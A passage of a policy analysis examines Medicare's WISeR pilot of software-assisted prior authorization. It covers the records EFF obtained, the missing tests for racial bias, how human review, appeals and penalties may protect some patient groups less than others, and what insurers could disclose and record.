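Hanson points out that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care or how individual patients fared. Sixteen hospitals in Washington told their state association in April that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to win approval. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous".

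The records do not seem to break any of this down by patient group. EFF's list of the released documents includes contracts, the companies' applications, cost estimates, status reports on the number and timing of decisions, and a guide to the companies' quality scores. It does not mention approval rates by race, sex, age or income, or the results of any test for bias, although EFF had requested such tests. CMS is still producing records, so a test may still turn up. But the discrimination item in its call for applicants named only disability, and I would be surprised if companies struggling to send out letters had found time for an audit that nobody had asked them to do.

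CMS could now test for racial bias in decisions under its WISeR model. BISG estimates race from surname and address, and every request must include both, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The analyst would have to compare patients within each state, because a comparison across all six would mix any effect of race with differences between the companies reviewing the requests. Innovaccer, for example, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request in Ohio until its software was ready, while Virtix turned down more than half of the requests it reviewed.

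### Whether the safeguards protect every group

CMS relies on human review, appeals and financial penalties to prevent wrongful denials. Each could work on average and still protect some patients less than others.

Human review changes decisions. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. Suppose that software approves 80% of requests in group A and 50% in group B, although patients in both groups have equal need, and that clinicians then approve 60% of the remainder in each. The final approval rates are 92% for group A and 80% for group B. Review has narrowed the gap from 30 points to 12, but half of group B's requests had to wait for it, compared with a fifth of group A's.

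Appeals may protect poorer patients least. A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal. But the appeal is against a denied claim, so somebody must first provide the treatment and risk not being paid. Before that, a doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary, but this takes staff time. If the companies wrongly denied 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 in group A but only 10 in group B won appeals, the companies would keep their payment for 60 wrongful denials in group A and 90 in group B. An auditor who counted successful appeals would wrongly conclude that group A had been treated worse.

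EFF found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. A company whose extra denials raised its payments by 12% would still gain slightly after a 10% cut. CMS can also terminate a company's participation if its decisions are often inaccurate, which is probably the stronger deterrent. CMS's audits check whether decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria, but they would have to report accuracy separately for each patient group to find a gap between groups.

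### The arguments over disclosure

Insurers and CMS defend algorithmic review mainly as fast and consistent. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas two human reviewers may read the same file differently. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reported that an automated tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, and CMS cites a pilot in which a model's recommendations on spinal surgery closely matched those of a group of physicians. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, said of its low early approval rates that he expected some variation at the start, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. His colleagues expect the rates to improve as doctors learn what paperwork to send.

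That is a reasonable expectation, but doctors will not all learn at the same speed. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests it approves at least 90% of the time. A large practice with staff to handle forms will probably qualify sooner than a small clinic in a poor area, and the clinic's patients would then face more of the delays. Consistency does not guarantee fairness either, since the care-management score applied one formula to every patient and still ranked Black patients too low.

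The other defence is the need for secrecy. Vendors compete on their models, and an insurer can fairly worry that publishing exact criteria would help dishonest billers word their claims. These are good reasons to protect the model's inputs and weights but poor reasons to withhold results by group, because a table of approval rates, waiting times and reversals for Black and white members reveals nothing useful to a competitor or a fraudster.

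EFF argues that the payment scheme rewards denial, that software recommendations influence the people who review them, and that the result can be discriminatory. The records support the first claim well. On the second, the Texas figures suggest that reviewers, at least in that state, were not simply deferring to the software. There is no evidence yet for or against the third, because nobody has published the comparison that would test it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR in effect handed some payment decisions to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. An attempt to repeal the pilot failed in the Senate in July, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December.

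### Reading the evidence on hospitals' tools

An insurer can inherit bias even if it runs no algorithm itself. If it pays for a treatment only when a patient's estimated kidney function is below 20, its decisions depend on the equation the laboratory uses, and a race-adjusted equation would delay approval for Black members. Insurers should ask which tools produce the figures in their coverage criteria and whether anyone has compared those tools' errors between groups.

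Once the federal disclosure requirement ends on 28 December, an insurer that wants to know how a hospital's tool performs for different groups will have to ask through its contract with the hospital. It should request the same results by group that a careful hospital would want from its vendor.

In return, insurers can supply claims that show readmissions to other hospitals, and they could pool cases from many small hospitals that each have too few of their own. But they should be careful about which outcome they supply, because they mostly hold spending data, the label that biased the care-management score.

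Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep a record of their own reviews, including the alerts that staff overrode, the outputs they reversed and the time each review took. Insurers should do the same for denials. They should also store the member's race, or an estimate of it, with each decision but hidden from the software and the reviewer.
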